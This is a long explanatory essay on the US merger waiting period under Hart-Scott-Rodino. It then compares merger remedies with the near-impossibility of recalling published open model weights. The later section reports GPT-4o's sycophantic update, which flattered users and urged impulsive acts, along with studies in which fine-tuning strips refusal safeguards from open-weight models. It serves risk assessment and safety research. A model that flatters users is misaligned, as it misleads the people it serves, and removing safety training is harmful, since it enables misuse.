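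Hughes, the bill's manager, answered that it might be "very difficult, if not impossible" for the Justice Department to judge a merger and collect enough proof within thirty days. This was awkward for supporters, who were arguing that the government could act in time if companies waited. But the agencies could extend the wait by asking for more information, and they needed less evidence for a preliminary injunction than to win the case. Hughes's answer suggested that the thirty days would serve mainly to identify the mergers that needed a closer look.

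Wiggins had a fair point that companies would have told the government everything it asked for and still not know whether their merger was safe. The Hepburn bill had offered them some immunity after a year. In 1976, however, a promise of immunity might have made the waiting period worse for business, because agencies with only one chance to object would have had a reason to challenge every doubtful merger before it ended.

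Thomas Kindness, another Ohio Republican, objected that the bill allowed the FTC to define its terms and exempt classes of mergers but gave it almost no guidance for doing so. Robert McClory, an Illinois Republican who supported the bill, worried that the agencies would use the filings to build "dossiers" on companies. The bill kept the filings confidential, except where the government needed them in a legal or administrative proceeding. McClory also wanted the agencies to have to return the filings, but the bill did not require this.

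### From the House bill to the final Act

Congress combined three antitrust measures in the final Act, with civil investigative demands in Title I, mergers in Title II, and lawsuits by states in Title III. The merger provisions were much closer to the House bill than to the Senate's. The table shows the Senate's version as Hutchinson described it in August, after the stay had been dropped.

| Provision | Senate version | House bill | Final Act |
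|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the purchase | Almost any sale outside ordinary business | At least 25 percent of the company, or more than $20 million | At least 15 percent of the company, or more than $15 million |
| First wait | 30 days | 30 days, or 21 for cash tender offers | 30 days, or 15 for cash tender offers |
| Extension by the agencies | 20 days after the answers, with no limit on repeats | 20 days after the answers, once; none for cash tender offers | 20 days after the answers, once; 10 for cash tender offers |
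| Companies below the size limits | The agencies could add them | Exempt | Exempt |

The final Act kept the company size thresholds of $100 million and $10 million, and the fine of up to $10,000 a day. It covered smaller purchases than the House bill had, so the estimate of 150 mergers a year was probably too low for the final law. One member of the House committee had complained that the original thresholds for purchases were too high. Cash tender offers got a shorter first wait, but the agencies could now extend it without going to court.

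Congress also slightly changed the relationship between the two agencies. The House bill would have required the FTC to consult the Justice Department before reporting to Congress each year on how the law was working, but the Act required the department's agreement, according to the FTC's *Annual Report to Congress*.

The Senate approved the final text on September 8, 1976, by 69 votes to 18 (Voteview, *Key Vote 94th Congress > Senate > Vote 1179*, 1976). The House followed on September 16 by 242 to 138 (Voteview, *94th Congress > House > Vote 1180*, 1976). These votes are a poor measure of opposition to the waiting period, because members had to accept or reject all three titles together. Title III, which let states sue for three times the damage antitrust violations had done to their residents, was much more controversial. The White House memo on the compromise reported "little controversy"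 over the merger provisions.

Ford signed the Act on September 30. In a statement quoted by the FTC, he welcomed the merger provisions because they would let the agencies investigate and sue "before often irreversible steps have been taken". He described the requirement as advance notice and did not mention the compulsory wait, although the wait was new and companies had already been notifying the FTC of some large mergers for years.

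The FTC still had to write the detailed rules, which ran to about 100 pages of small print and did not take effect until September 1978. In an article available from the Cato Institute, Hugh Latimer called them "a case of runaway regulation" and complained that they covered hundreds of transactions a year.

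## What changed after the waiting period took effect

Once the rules took effect in September 1978, the agencies could examine most of the largest mergers while the companies were still separate. The FTC wrote in its *Fourth Annual Report to Congress*, which covers 1980, that the waiting period had "largely eliminated" the midnight merger.

The agencies' cases fit that claim. Of the 27 merger cases and settlements the FTC listed from 1980, nine concerned deals that predated the program or that companies had not had to report. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, the two agencies acted against 18 mergers, according to the FTC's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025*. Companies had reported all but two of them in advance.

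These counts show when the agencies act, but not that they catch more harmful mergers than before, because an agency that receives a list of large planned mergers will find most of its cases on that list, regardless of what happens with other mergers.

The Act also changed how companies behave during an investigation. Companies that are slow to answer an agency's demand for more information, called a second request, now delay their own merger. Baer said this produced cooperation that the FTC rarely saw when it investigated completed mergers.

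The government still has to persuade a judge to block a merger, and it sometimes fails. In 1980 the Justice Department asked for preliminary injunctions in three merger cases. It won one, settled another, and lost the third, over Siemens's purchase of Searle Diagnostics. In 2025 the FTC sued to keep the investment firm GTCR from combining the two largest makers of coatings for medical devices. The judge ruled against the FTC, although the lawsuit had led the companies to sell part of one coatings business.

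In another case from 2025, the FTC persuaded a judge to stop Edwards Lifesciences from buying JenaValve, which was developing a device to treat a leaking heart valve. According to the FTC's complaint, Edwards had closed its purchase of JenaValve's nearest competitor a day before it signed the JenaValve deal. The companies abandoned the deal after the injunction, so nobody had to separate them.

### Questar and Kern River

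Baer compared El Paso, which lasted seventeen years, with a case that the FTC's Bureau of Competition handled in 1995, when he was its director. Questar was the only company transporting natural gas to Salt Lake City. It wanted to buy half of Kern River Gas Transmission, the only pipeline that might have competed with it there. As in El Paso, the potential competitor was already affecting prices, since Questar had given some large customers discounts to keep them from switching.

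The companies had to report the deal and wait. The FTC investigated, found evidence that removing Kern River as a competitor was a main reason for the purchase, and authorized a request for an injunction in December 1995. The companies quickly abandoned the deal, ending the case within months, and Kern River went back to looking for customers.

The comparison is useful, but it exaggerates what the waiting period achieved. The government had known about El Paso's purchase for twenty-nine months before the asset merger, so advance notice cannot explain much of the difference. Questar also never challenged the FTC's evidence at trial. The FTC filed in federal court in Utah, where El Paso had won, and another Utah judge might have ruled for Questar.

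The companies' incentives probably mattered more. El Paso already owned Pacific Northwest during most of its lawsuit, while Questar would have had to fight for a business it did not yet own. That made it easier for the FTC to stop a harmful deal, but it would also have made it easier to stop a harmless one, as Treasury Secretary Simon had warned in 1976.

Even a deal that never closes can do some harm while it is pending. Kern River's negotiations with possible customers stalled while it waited on Questar's purchase, and those customers lost some months of competition. Customers in California may have lost much more.

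The waiting period also lets an agency settle a case before the companies combine. First Data owned MoneyGram and wanted to buy the company that owned Western Union, the only other service consumers in the United States could use to wire money. The FTC allowed the purchase after First Data agreed to sell MoneyGram and keep it independent until the sale. MoneyGram then advertised a promotional price as much as 70 percent below Western Union's. Baer estimated that the settlement saved customers $15 million to $30 million a year, though a promotional price is weak evidence of later prices.

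### How many companies have to wait

The House and Senate committees expected companies to report about 100 to 150 mergers a year. FTC staff had estimated 650 to 750. Companies reported 861 in fiscal 1979, the first full year, and 3,087 in fiscal 1996.

Inflation explains part of the increase, because the law's size limits were fixed in dollars. A purchase that cost $15 million in 1976 would have cost about $41 million in 1996 if its price had risen with consumer prices. So each year the law covered businesses that Congress would have considered too small in 1976. Under an amendment passed in 2000, the FTC now adjusts the limits each year for the growth of the economy. The minimum size for a reportable deal rose to $126.4 million in February 2025.

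| Period | Mergers reported | Second requests | Share receiving a second request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar 1979 | 868 | 109 | 12.6 percent |
| January to November 1980 | 735 | 66 | 9.0 percent |
| Fiscal 2016 | 1,832 | 54 | 3.0 percent |
| Fiscal 2021 | 3,520 | 66 | 1.9 percent |
| Fiscal 2025 | 2,006 | 41 | 2.1 percent |

The shares from 2016 onward exclude filings that could not have led to a second request, such as incomplete ones. Regulators issued fewer second requests in 2025 than in 1979, although companies reported more than twice as many mergers.

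In fiscal 2025 the agencies opened an initial investigation into 9.7 percent of the mergers that they could have examined in depth. They took action against 16 reported mergers, so companies reported about 125 mergers for every one the agencies opposed. That ratio is far higher than Congress had reason to expect in 1976, so limiting the burden of the wait on harmless mergers matters even more.

The agencies were much more likely to look closely at large deals. In fiscal 2025, they issued second requests for four of the 19 deals worth more than $10 billion and for four of the 542 worth less than $300 million. In 1996, Baer opposed a proposal to exempt smaller deals because a small deal can still remove the only competitor in a small market. One of his examples was a deal worth less than $50 million, in which Automatic Data Processing bought a rival in information systems for automobile salvage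 yards.

More companies are now filing. *November HSR reported transactions jump to 260 as fiscal 2027 moves ahead* (Robinson, 2026) lists a preliminary count of 2,555 reported mergers for fiscal 2026. The final number will probably be lower, because the preliminary count for fiscal 2025 fell by about 4.5 percent after corrections. A similar correction would leave about 2,440.

### Latimer's criticism and the cost of filing

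In a 1979 article available from the Cato Institute, Latimer, a Washington lawyer, complained that the FTC had turned 2,000 words of law into 100,000 words of rules. Companies had reported 560 deals in about the first six months, he wrote, while the Senate committee had predicted fewer than 100 a year. He thought most of the cost fell on companies making fairly small purchases that had little or nothing to do with antitrust.

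He was right about the numbers. The 868 deals reported in 1979 were almost nine times the Senate committee's upper figure. That November, the FTC accepted part of the criticism and exempted many of the smallest deals, a change it expected to cut filings by about a fifth. Filings fell 20.7 percent in the first seven months of 1980, compared with the same months of 1979, but then began to rise again.

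Some of the rules' complexity had a purpose. Latimer objected to a rule that made large companies work out the fair market value of assets they bought, even when the price was below the reporting limit. He saw the rule as a way for the FTC to extend its authority. But a rule that relied only on the companies' own prices would have made it easier for them to hide deals, as Sara Lee later did.

The FTC estimates that the usual form takes about 37 hours to prepare. Companies submitted 3,851 filings in fiscal 2025, usually two for each merger, which at that rate would have taken about 142,000 hours. This excludes the time spent answering second requests, which far fewer companies receive but which can require a very large number of documents.

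The waiting period also delays harmless mergers. An agency can grant early termination of the first 30-day wait, and in 1996 well over half of reported mergers received it, usually after about 15 days. The agencies suspended the practice in February 2021, after a surge in filings had begun. For mergers reported in fiscal 2022 through 2024, they granted only eight of 2,983 requests. They have since resumed the practice, but in fiscal 2025 they granted 265 of 911 requests, or 29 percent, compared with 80 percent in 2016.

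A month's delay may matter little when a deal takes several months to complete anyway. But the agencies can make the waiting period more burdensome without a change in the law by declining to end it early.

### The law in late 2026

The basic system from 1976 is still in force, although the wait after companies answer a second request is now usually thirty days instead of twenty. Companies often agree to wait longer. Robinson reports that the FTC sued to stop Cintas from buying UniFirst on December 2, 2026, two months after both companies had finished answering their second requests.

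The main recent dispute is over the form that companies file. In 2024 the FTC adopted a longer version that required more information about companies' suppliers, earlier acquisitions and products under development. The agency estimated that the average filing would take 68 hours. Business groups sued, and a federal court in Texas struck down the new form in February 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Developments in Hart-Scott-Rodino Merger Review* (2026).

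The judge's reasoning was close to Latimer's. About 92 percent of reported deals lead to no investigation, so nearly every company would pay for information that the agencies would use in only a few cases. The FTC also could not name one illegal merger in the previous 46 years that the new form would have prevented. That is a demanding test, since the agencies might never have learned of such a merger, but the FTC was asking thousands of companies to do more work with little evidence that it would help.

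The FTC appealed, and the appeals court refused to restore the form during the appeal. Companies can use the old form again, although the agencies still accept the new one. In March 2026 the agencies asked the public whether they should change the reporting requirements in other ways. One question was about deals in which a company hires another firm's key employees and licenses its technology without formally buying the firm. Such deals resemble the asset-purchase loophole that Congress closed in 1950.

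A 2022 bill would have extended the first waiting period from 30 days to 120 for most deals, but it did not pass. In 2024, FTC chair Lina Khan also called for a longer period because the agencies were receiving more filings, and more complicated ones, than in 1976. A longer first wait would help the agencies with difficult mergers, but most of the added delay would fall on mergers they never investigate.

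The Justice Department, by contrast, introduced a more targeted second request in July 2026, which Law360's *Assessing DOJ Antitrust's New, Faster Merger Review Option* describes as friendlier to business. That September, Law360's *FTC's Ferguson* reported that the FTC now challenges mergers only in federal court. This largely resolves Justice Fortas's old objection that the FTC would argue against a merger in court and then judge the merger itself.

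The system also depends on honest filings. Automatic Data Processing reported its salvage-yard deal in 1995 but left out internal documents the form required. The agencies let the deal close and learned of the omission only after customers complained. The company paid a $2.97 million penalty, and the FTC then brought a monopoly case over the purchase.

The maximum penalty has risen from $10,000 to $53,088 a day. In January 2025 the Justice Department accused the investment firm KKR of altering or withholding documents in its filings and sometimes not filing at all. The department put the maximum penalty at more than $650 million, and KKR has proposed to settle for $250 million. The court had a deadline of December 22, 2026 in the case.

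### What happened when Congress exempted smaller deals

Comparing enforcement before and after 1978 cannot isolate the waiting period's effect, because merger law, the courts and the economy also changed. A better test came in 2000, when Congress raised the main size threshold for reporting from $15 million to $50 million. From early 2001, companies no longer had to report many deals that would have required a report a few months earlier, but Section 7 still applied to them.

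In *Stealth Consolidation* (2019), the economist Thomas Wollmann compared the newly exempt deals with larger ones that companies still had to report. Investigations of the exempt deals fell almost to zero, and a larger share of those deals were between companies in the same industry. Larger deals did not show the same change, so a general rise in mergers between competitors is an unlikely explanation.

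This is much stronger evidence than Baer's comparison of two pipeline cases. It suggests that the reporting system had been deterring some mergers, so the agencies never had to challenge them, and that companies pursued such mergers once they thought the agencies weren't watching.

The study has limits. Two companies in the same broad industry may not compete with each other, and a merger between competitors may still be good for customers. The technology boom was ending in 2001, which may have affected small and large deals differently. Congress also removed the duties to report and to wait at the same time, so Wollmann could not separate their effects, and notice alone might have prevented some of the same mergers.

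*How to Get Away with Merger* (Wollmann, 2020) examines purchases of dialysis clinics, many of which were too small to require reporting. Purchases that left patients with fewer competing providers usually went ahead if they were exempt, but the FTC often required buyers to sell clinics if the purchases were reported. Wollmann linked the exempt purchases to more hospital stays and lower survival among patients. The effects may be smaller in other industries, because dialysis patients need treatment several times a week and cannot easily travel far.

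John Kepler, Vic Naiker and Christopher Stewart found signs that companies also adjust deals to avoid reporting them. In *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (2023), they counted about 40 percent more deals than expected just below the size limit. Some of those companies may simply have wanted to avoid the paperwork, but the researchers found that prices and profit margins tended to rise afterwards.

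### Mergers challenged after they closed

The agencies can still sue over a completed merger, including one that they have already examined. They rarely do, and the results have varied.

Evanston Northwestern Healthcare, a hospital group near Chicago, merged with Highland Park Hospital in 2000. The FTC challenged the merger in 2004 and ruled in 2007 that it was illegal and had raised prices. Because the merger had already happened, the FTC could rely on actual prices instead of a forecast. But it left the hospitals together because it thought that separating them after seven years would be expensive and might endanger improvements in patient care. It ordered the group to set up separate teams to negotiate with insurers, a much weaker remedy than restoring an independent hospital.

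Bazaarvoice, which supplied the software that online stores use to collect and display product reviews, bought its main competitor, PowerReviews, in 2012 for about $168 million. The companies did not have to report the deal. The Justice Department sued in January 2013, and a judge ruled against Bazaarvoice a year later. In July 2014 Bazaarvoice sold PowerReviews to Viewpoints for $30 million.

Bazaarvoice sold PowerReviews about two years after buying it, compared with almost seventeen years in El Paso's case. But the price was less than a fifth of what Bazaarvoice had paid, so PowerReviews may have lost much of its value in that time. The settlement also required Bazaarvoice to help the new owner compete, including by letting it distribute reviews through Bazaarvoice's network. Without that help, PowerReviews could not immediately compete as it had before.

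The two cases suggest that speed matters, though hospitals and software companies differ in many other ways.

The FTC's case against Meta came after a much longer delay. Meta, then called Facebook, bought Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014, and the FTC let both purchases close. It sued in 2020, arguing that Meta had used the purchases to keep a monopoly over what the agency called personal social networking services. Judge James Boasberg dismissed the case after a trial in 2025 because he found that Meta was not a monopoly. In October 2026 the FTC was asking an appeals court to revive the case, according to MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026).

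Meta's argument depends partly on how social media has changed. MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026) reports that Meta, in its response to the appeal, said friends' posts now make up less than 15 percent of Facebook's news feed and 5 percent of Instagram's. Meta may therefore compete with services that few people would have called its rivals in 2012. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also opposes the appeal, partly because it disagrees with the FTC's account of competition in social media, according to Law360's *Chamber Says FTC's Meta Appeal Trying To 'Rewrite' Law*.

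The dismissal shows another risk of waiting. The market can change so much after a merger that the government can no longer prove its case, and nobody can know whether the market would have changed in the same way if the companies had stayed separate. The FTC lost before a judge had to decide on a remedy, so the dismissal does not show that Instagram and WhatsApp would be impossible to separate from Meta.

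The case also confirms the worry Charles Wiggins raised in 1976. A company can own a business for many years after the agencies let the purchase close and still not know whether it can keep it.

### Selling a whole business or only part of one

The waiting period let the agencies seek remedies before a merger closed, but it did not guarantee that the remedies would work. When the agencies object to only part of a merger, they often let it close if the companies agree to sell some of their assets. This remedy works only if the buyer of those assets can compete with the merged company.

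In 1995 the FTC began a small study of its recent orders. It found that companies sometimes could not find a buyer for a narrow line of products. Baer responded with a plan to sell larger packages of assets and, where possible, to find the buyer before the merger closed. The FTC had already cut the average time for a sale from about fifteen months to ten, and Baer thought ten was still too long.

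The FTC published a larger study in 1999, covering 37 sales that it had ordered in the early 1990s. In 28 of them, the buyer was able to operate in the market. Buyers of whole working businesses generally did better than buyers of selected assets, who might need the seller's help with supplies or technology. The seller had little reason to help a new competitor succeed.

A second study, published in 2017, covered orders from 2006 through 2012. The FTC judged that more than 80 percent of its orders had maintained or restored competition. Every sale of a whole working business succeeded. Sales of only selected assets succeeded about 70 percent of the time when the competitors had not yet merged.

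These results are much better than those Elzinga found for the 1950s. The comparison is rough, because the FTC was judging its own work and used a different definition of success. It also chose which mergers to settle, and it may have required companies to sell a whole business where a sale was already likely to work.

The difference between whole businesses and selected assets fits older cases such as du Pont's and Hooker Chemical's. A waiting period helps most when it lets the agencies find a working business and keep it intact until somebody else can buy it.

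## What can be undone after a model's weights are published

When a court ruled against a merger, it could order the buyer to sell, because the buyer held whatever was left of the acquired company. Once a model's weights are published, thousands of people may have copies, and neither the developer nor a court has a list of those people.

### From upload to product

An open-weight release starts when the developer uploads the model's files to a public site for sharing AI models, often Hugging Face. Other people download the files. Some post copies, called mirrors, some convert the files so that the model runs on a different kind of device, and others fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own data. Companies then build the original or a fine-tuned version into products. A fine-tuned version can go through all of these steps again.

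A developer who regrets the release has several possible remedies, and most of them fail early.

| Remedy | Step at which it stops being enough | What it can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting the files | Download | Make the model harder to find |
| Takedown requests | Mirroring | Remove public copies, one site at a time |
| Ending the license | Download, if the license is permissive; otherwise mirroring | Stop companies that want to obey the law |
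| A corrected version | Conversion and fine-tuning | Protect people who choose to install it |
| Liability | Fine-tuning and reuse | Compensate some victims and deter companies that a court can identify |

The MIT license, which many developers use, lets anyone copy and redistribute the files and has no clause for taking that permission back. Microsoft published an image generator called Mage-Flow under it and later removed the model from Hugging Face. A user, M-vdBerg, had downloaded the files around July 30, 2026, and posted an unmodified copy. M-vdBerg offers in *Mage-Flow* to take the copy down if anyone with rights to it asks, but this seems to be a courtesy. Under a stricter license, the developer could end a user's permission, but it would have to find the user first.

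*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that a company hosting a model can fix it for everyone at once, while a corrected version of published weights helps only those who adopt it. A business that has fine-tuned the old version would have to repeat the work, and somebody who is misusing the old version has good reason to keep it. Z.AI, which develops the open-weight GLM models, wrote the framework with Concordia AI, an AI safety organization. Z.AI has an interest in defending open releases, which makes its admissions about their limits somewhat more credible.

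Liability lasts longest, since a victim can sue a company years after a release. But several people in different countries may alter a model before it does any harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that this makes it harder to decide who is accountable. Researchers can sometimes work out from a model's weights which earlier model it came from. That may lead a court to the original developer, but it will not identify the person who misused the model.

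A developer needs none of these remedies before it publishes the weights, because it can still withhold them. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages for this reason. Vetted security partners tested the model in controlled settings, then Z.AI gave more people access through its servers, and it published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. It could have stopped at any stage before that. If a developer decides after publication that a model is too dangerous, Tse and colleagues can suggest only that everyone else adapt.

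### How OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o

Hosted models are much easier to correct. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which people used through ChatGPT, and the new version turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company released and withdrew the update in about five days. OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24, and finished it on Friday. By Sunday it knew something was wrong. Late that night it reduced the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

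OpenAI tested the update before releasing it, and both the test results and a trial with a small number of users looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead. Ordinary use revealed the problem within days. A longer wait would have helped only if OpenAI had used it to look for sycophancy.

The rollback fixed the fault for everyone, including people who never knew about it. It could not undo what users had already done on bad advice, so even a hosted model can cause interim harm.

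Casper and colleagues compare this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI published later in 2025. It had more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face, though the number of users may be much smaller, because one person or automated system can download a model many times. If OpenAI had found a similar fault in gpt-oss, it could only have published a better version and asked people to switch.

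### Models that companies tried to withdraw

Microsoft deleted a language model called WizardLM-2 in April 2024, a few hours after its researchers published it. They said they had "accidentally missed" a required safety test. Microsoft's policy required its Deployment Safety Board to approve a model before publication, according to a news report quoted in Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers*. The researchers were still able to upload the files without this check.

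Microsoft withdrew WizardLM-2 within a few hours, but several people had already downloaded it and soon posted it again on Hugging Face and GitHub, as reported in 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. OctoAI, a company that ran open models for paying customers, had also added the model to its service before the withdrawal. It then published its own test, *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*.

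WizardLM-2 was untested, but Microsoft had not found it dangerous, so the copies may have done no harm. The model was a fine-tuned version of Mixtral-8x22B, which the French company Mistral AI had published. Erasing every copy of WizardLM-2 would have left Mixtral available for anyone to fine-tune again.

The reason for the other well-known withdrawal of 2024 is less clear. Runway, one of the companies behind the 2022 image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, removed it from Hugging Face in August 2024. Researchers had found child abuse images in the data used to train such models, and one of them, David Thiel of Stanford, wanted companies to withdraw the "tainted models". Runway described the removal as a "planned deprecation" of research models that nobody was actively maintaining, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.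 IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) raised the possibility that child abuse imagery was the reason. Runway's statement did not mention the abuse images, but both explanations could be true.

The model stayed easy to get after Runway removed its page from Hugging Face. An account named SD v1.5 community had a copy on the same site by September 7, 2024, and in November 2025 the site showed 2.36 million downloads for that copy.

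Stability AI, which had funded Stable Diffusion 1.5, had earlier asked Hugging Face to take the model down as a leak of its intellectual property. Hugging Face's *Legal issue(s)* records that the site flagged the model while it waited for a formal legal request, and that Stability then withdrew its complaint. If the claim had succeeded, Hugging Face could have disabled the page, but that would not have affected copies people had already downloaded.

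On August 25, 2025, Microsoft published VibeVoice, a model that turns text into realistic speech. Eleven days later it removed the code after finding uses "inconsistent with the stated intent", which it did not describe. Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025) page still linked to the weights of the smaller version in 2026. The larger version had disappeared from Microsoft's account, but a user had saved a copy on September 4, 2025, the day before Microsoft removed the code, according to the mirror *vibevoice-models*. By June 2026 another project, *VibeVoice CoreAI*, had converted that version to run on Apple computers.

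The mirror's description lists three protections that Microsoft had added: a spoken disclaimer, a hidden watermark in the audio, and a log of requests. It claims that all three are built into the weights. This is doubtful for the log, because a separate program has to record the requests, and people who run their own copies can choose one that doesn't.

Withdrawing a model can also make the remaining copies harder to trust. M-vdBerg says the copy of Mage-Flow is identical to the original and provides checksums, short codes for detecting changes to a file. But the original's version number is still a placeholder, and users can no longer compare the copy with Microsoft's page, so they have to trust a stranger or find another copy to compare it with.

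Takedowns still have some effect. Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models designed to imitate real people and deleted at least 50,000 of them. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how users moved thousands of these to Hugging Face, some with software that transferred them in batches. On these figures, only about a tenth of the deleted models reappeared there, although others may have gone to less visible sites. Somebody looking for a particular model might give up if it takes an hour to find, but a determined person would keep looking and needs to find only one copy.

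### What fades with time

The four meanings of "irreversible" that apply to mergers fit open weights differently. Publishing weights ends the developer's exclusive control but destroys nothing, since the developer keeps the model and can still sell access to it. A court could have ordered a company to rebuild a cement plant, though it would have been expensive. Nobody can carry out an order to erase every copy of a model, because many are on private computers.

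A remedy for a published model can also come too late, and that point arrives much sooner than it did for mergers. El Paso took years to become hard to separate from Pacific Northwest, while Microsoft lost control of WizardLM-2 within hours. The interim harm from a merger stopped when the buyer sold the business, but harm from a published model may continue for as long as anyone wants to use copies of it.

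Time does help in one way, because a published model becomes less important as better ones appear. ZXC172 calls the model several major generations behind in *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, an archive copy that was still online in July 2026. The model's millions of downloads show that many people still had a use for it, but it no longer gave them an advantage over people with newer tools.

Other people can also strengthen their defenses. When a software company fixes a security flaw, it protects its customers from every model that could have exploited that flaw, including copies that nobody can recall. Synthetic DNA companies can check orders for dangerous sequences. Tse and colleagues treat this "societal resilience" as part of deciding whether a release is safe, so the same model might be too dangerous one year and acceptable a few years later. This works only if defenses improve faster than the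 models that attackers can get.

A published model becomes less dangerous as newer models surpass it, especially for harms that depend on having a better model than other people. For example, an old model that finds software flaws is less of a threat once defenders have used newer models to find and fix the same flaws.

The release of better models does much less to reduce harm where an old model is already good enough to cause it. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child abuse images. Offenders do not need the best image generator for this, so a better one does not make the old one less harmful. The images also remain after the model is obsolete. A cloned voice that can fool somebody's parents on the telephone will probably still fool them in five years. If a model could give a novice enough help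 to make a biological weapon, it could still do so after a more knowledgeable model was released.

A model can also become more dangerous after its release, because people may fine-tune it with better data or connect it to better tools. If the newer models are open too, the danger persists in a more capable model.

### Whether safeguards survive in published weights

If nobody can recall the copies, the only protection left is what the developer built into the weights. Hosted models often have separate filters that check requests and answers, but people who run a model themselves can leave those out. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but further training can undo this.

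Researchers have tried to make refusals harder to remove. Casper and colleagues found that these safeguards did much worse in outside tests than their inventors had reported. Inventors often reported that their safeguards had survived thousands or tens of thousands of examples of hostile retraining. In outside tests, the best lasted for several hundred steps, each a small adjustment to the weights. Altering even a model that resisted several thousand steps might take an attacker only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

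*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, including five that other researchers had specially hardened. None kept its safeguards under the most effective modification, and the altered models kept most of their general ability. Most of the models were small, and the tests measured whether a model would answer harmful requests, not whether its answers would help anyone do serious damage.

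A more promising approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, after removing documents related to biological threats from the training data of some of them. In the two-stage version of their filter, a program first searched for suspicious terms, and a small AI model then reviewed the documents that contained at least two. This added less than 1 percent to the computing needed for training. A stricter version skipped the review and removed every document the search picked out, about 8 percent of the total in the main stage of training.

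The filtered models performed about as well as the others on unrelated subjects. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing material with up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens, or pieces of words, of relevant scientific text. The models still performed poorly on it. They withstood more than ten times as much retraining as models protected by earlier methods. Their performance on the material also stayed poor after ordinary retraining on unrelated text, which quickly undid one of the earlier methods.

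This is the best evidence so far that a safeguard can outlast publication, but the attack was small. It took about 17 hours on two processors, and a government or a large criminal group could run a much larger one. The researchers used multiple-choice biology questions as a stand-in for dangerous ability, and their models were much smaller than the leading ones. The filtered models could also use dangerous information when somebody supplied it in the question, as a search tool might. Adding another safeguard helped with that, but no combination withstood both retraining and supplied information. Filtering may also suit biology better than computer security, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

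For gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI instead assumed that attackers would remove the safeguards and tried to measure what they would gain. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) considers whether an attacker could retrain the larger model until it reached the "High" level of danger in biology, chemistry or computer security. It also considers whether the release would significantly improve on the biological abilities of models that anyone could already download.

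Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) based their tests in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* on a hypothetical attacker with expert staff and more than $1 million to spend on computing, but without the means to build a similar model from scratch. They first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without reducing its abilities. Then they trained it to perform as well as possible in biology, using web browsing, and in computer security, using hacking puzzles.

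OpenAI's researchers compared the results with o3, a hosted model that the company had rated below High. In biology, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of four internal tests and did worse on the other three. In outside tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 (an open-weight Chinese model) with browsing. In computer security, it did worse than o3 on the hacking puzzles, and neither model could break into the simulated networks without hints. OpenAI's safety advisory group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High, and the company published it.

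Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported this kind of test before release. OpenAI was judging its own product, but the tests were serious. One comparison probably made gpt-oss look worse than it was, because the researchers did not retrain the rival open models in the same way, and those models may have been more capable than their scores suggested.

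The tests measured only what attackers could do with the methods of 2025. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that better tools, more data or further training might get more capability out of the model. OpenAI could repeat the tests later, but it could not withdraw the weights if the results were bad. The researchers also warned that a series of releases could together reach a high level of danger, even if each added only a little and looked acceptable compared with the last.

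OpenAI's results on filtering were less encouraging than those of O'Brien and colleagues. OpenAI cut several biology datasets by about half before training gpt-oss, but the model knew roughly as much biology as a similar OpenAI model trained without that cut. The two findings are compatible, because a model may learn most of what the relevant documents contain from half of them but has much less to learn from when almost all of them are removed.

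Safeguards in published weights can therefore slow some attackers, but developers cannot yet say by how much. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists the effectiveness of these safeguards against real attacks as a gap in the evidence, partly because researchers still have trouble testing the safeguards reliably.

### What people gain from open weights

Much of this research was possible only because developers had published weights. Hossain and colleagues altered 21 models to find their weaknesses, which they could not have done if they could only send the models questions over the internet. O'Brien and colleagues published their own models so that others could study how missing data affects what a model knows. Casper and colleagues, who take the risks seriously, credit the release of DeepSeek R1 with enabling independent safety research on a model close to the most advanced ones.

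Outsiders can also use the weights to check a developer's claims about a model's behavior. They cannot check everything, because most developers don't publish the training data and code needed to fully repeat the training.

Open weights give users more privacy and control. A hospital can run a model on its own computers without sending patients' records to another company, and people with poor internet connections can run one offline. Speakers of less common languages can fine-tune a model for their language even if its developer had no commercial reason to do so. The largest models need expensive equipment and skilled staff, so individuals benefit mainly from smaller ones, such as the version of VibeVoice that runs on a Mac.

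The effect on competition is harder to measure. Mistral published Mixtral, Microsoft's researchers improved it, and OctoAI sold access to the result, and none of them had to build the whole product. This let a small company offer its customers a new model within days. This example does not show how much customers saved, or whether open weights can weaken the largest developers, which still have far more computing power than most rivals.

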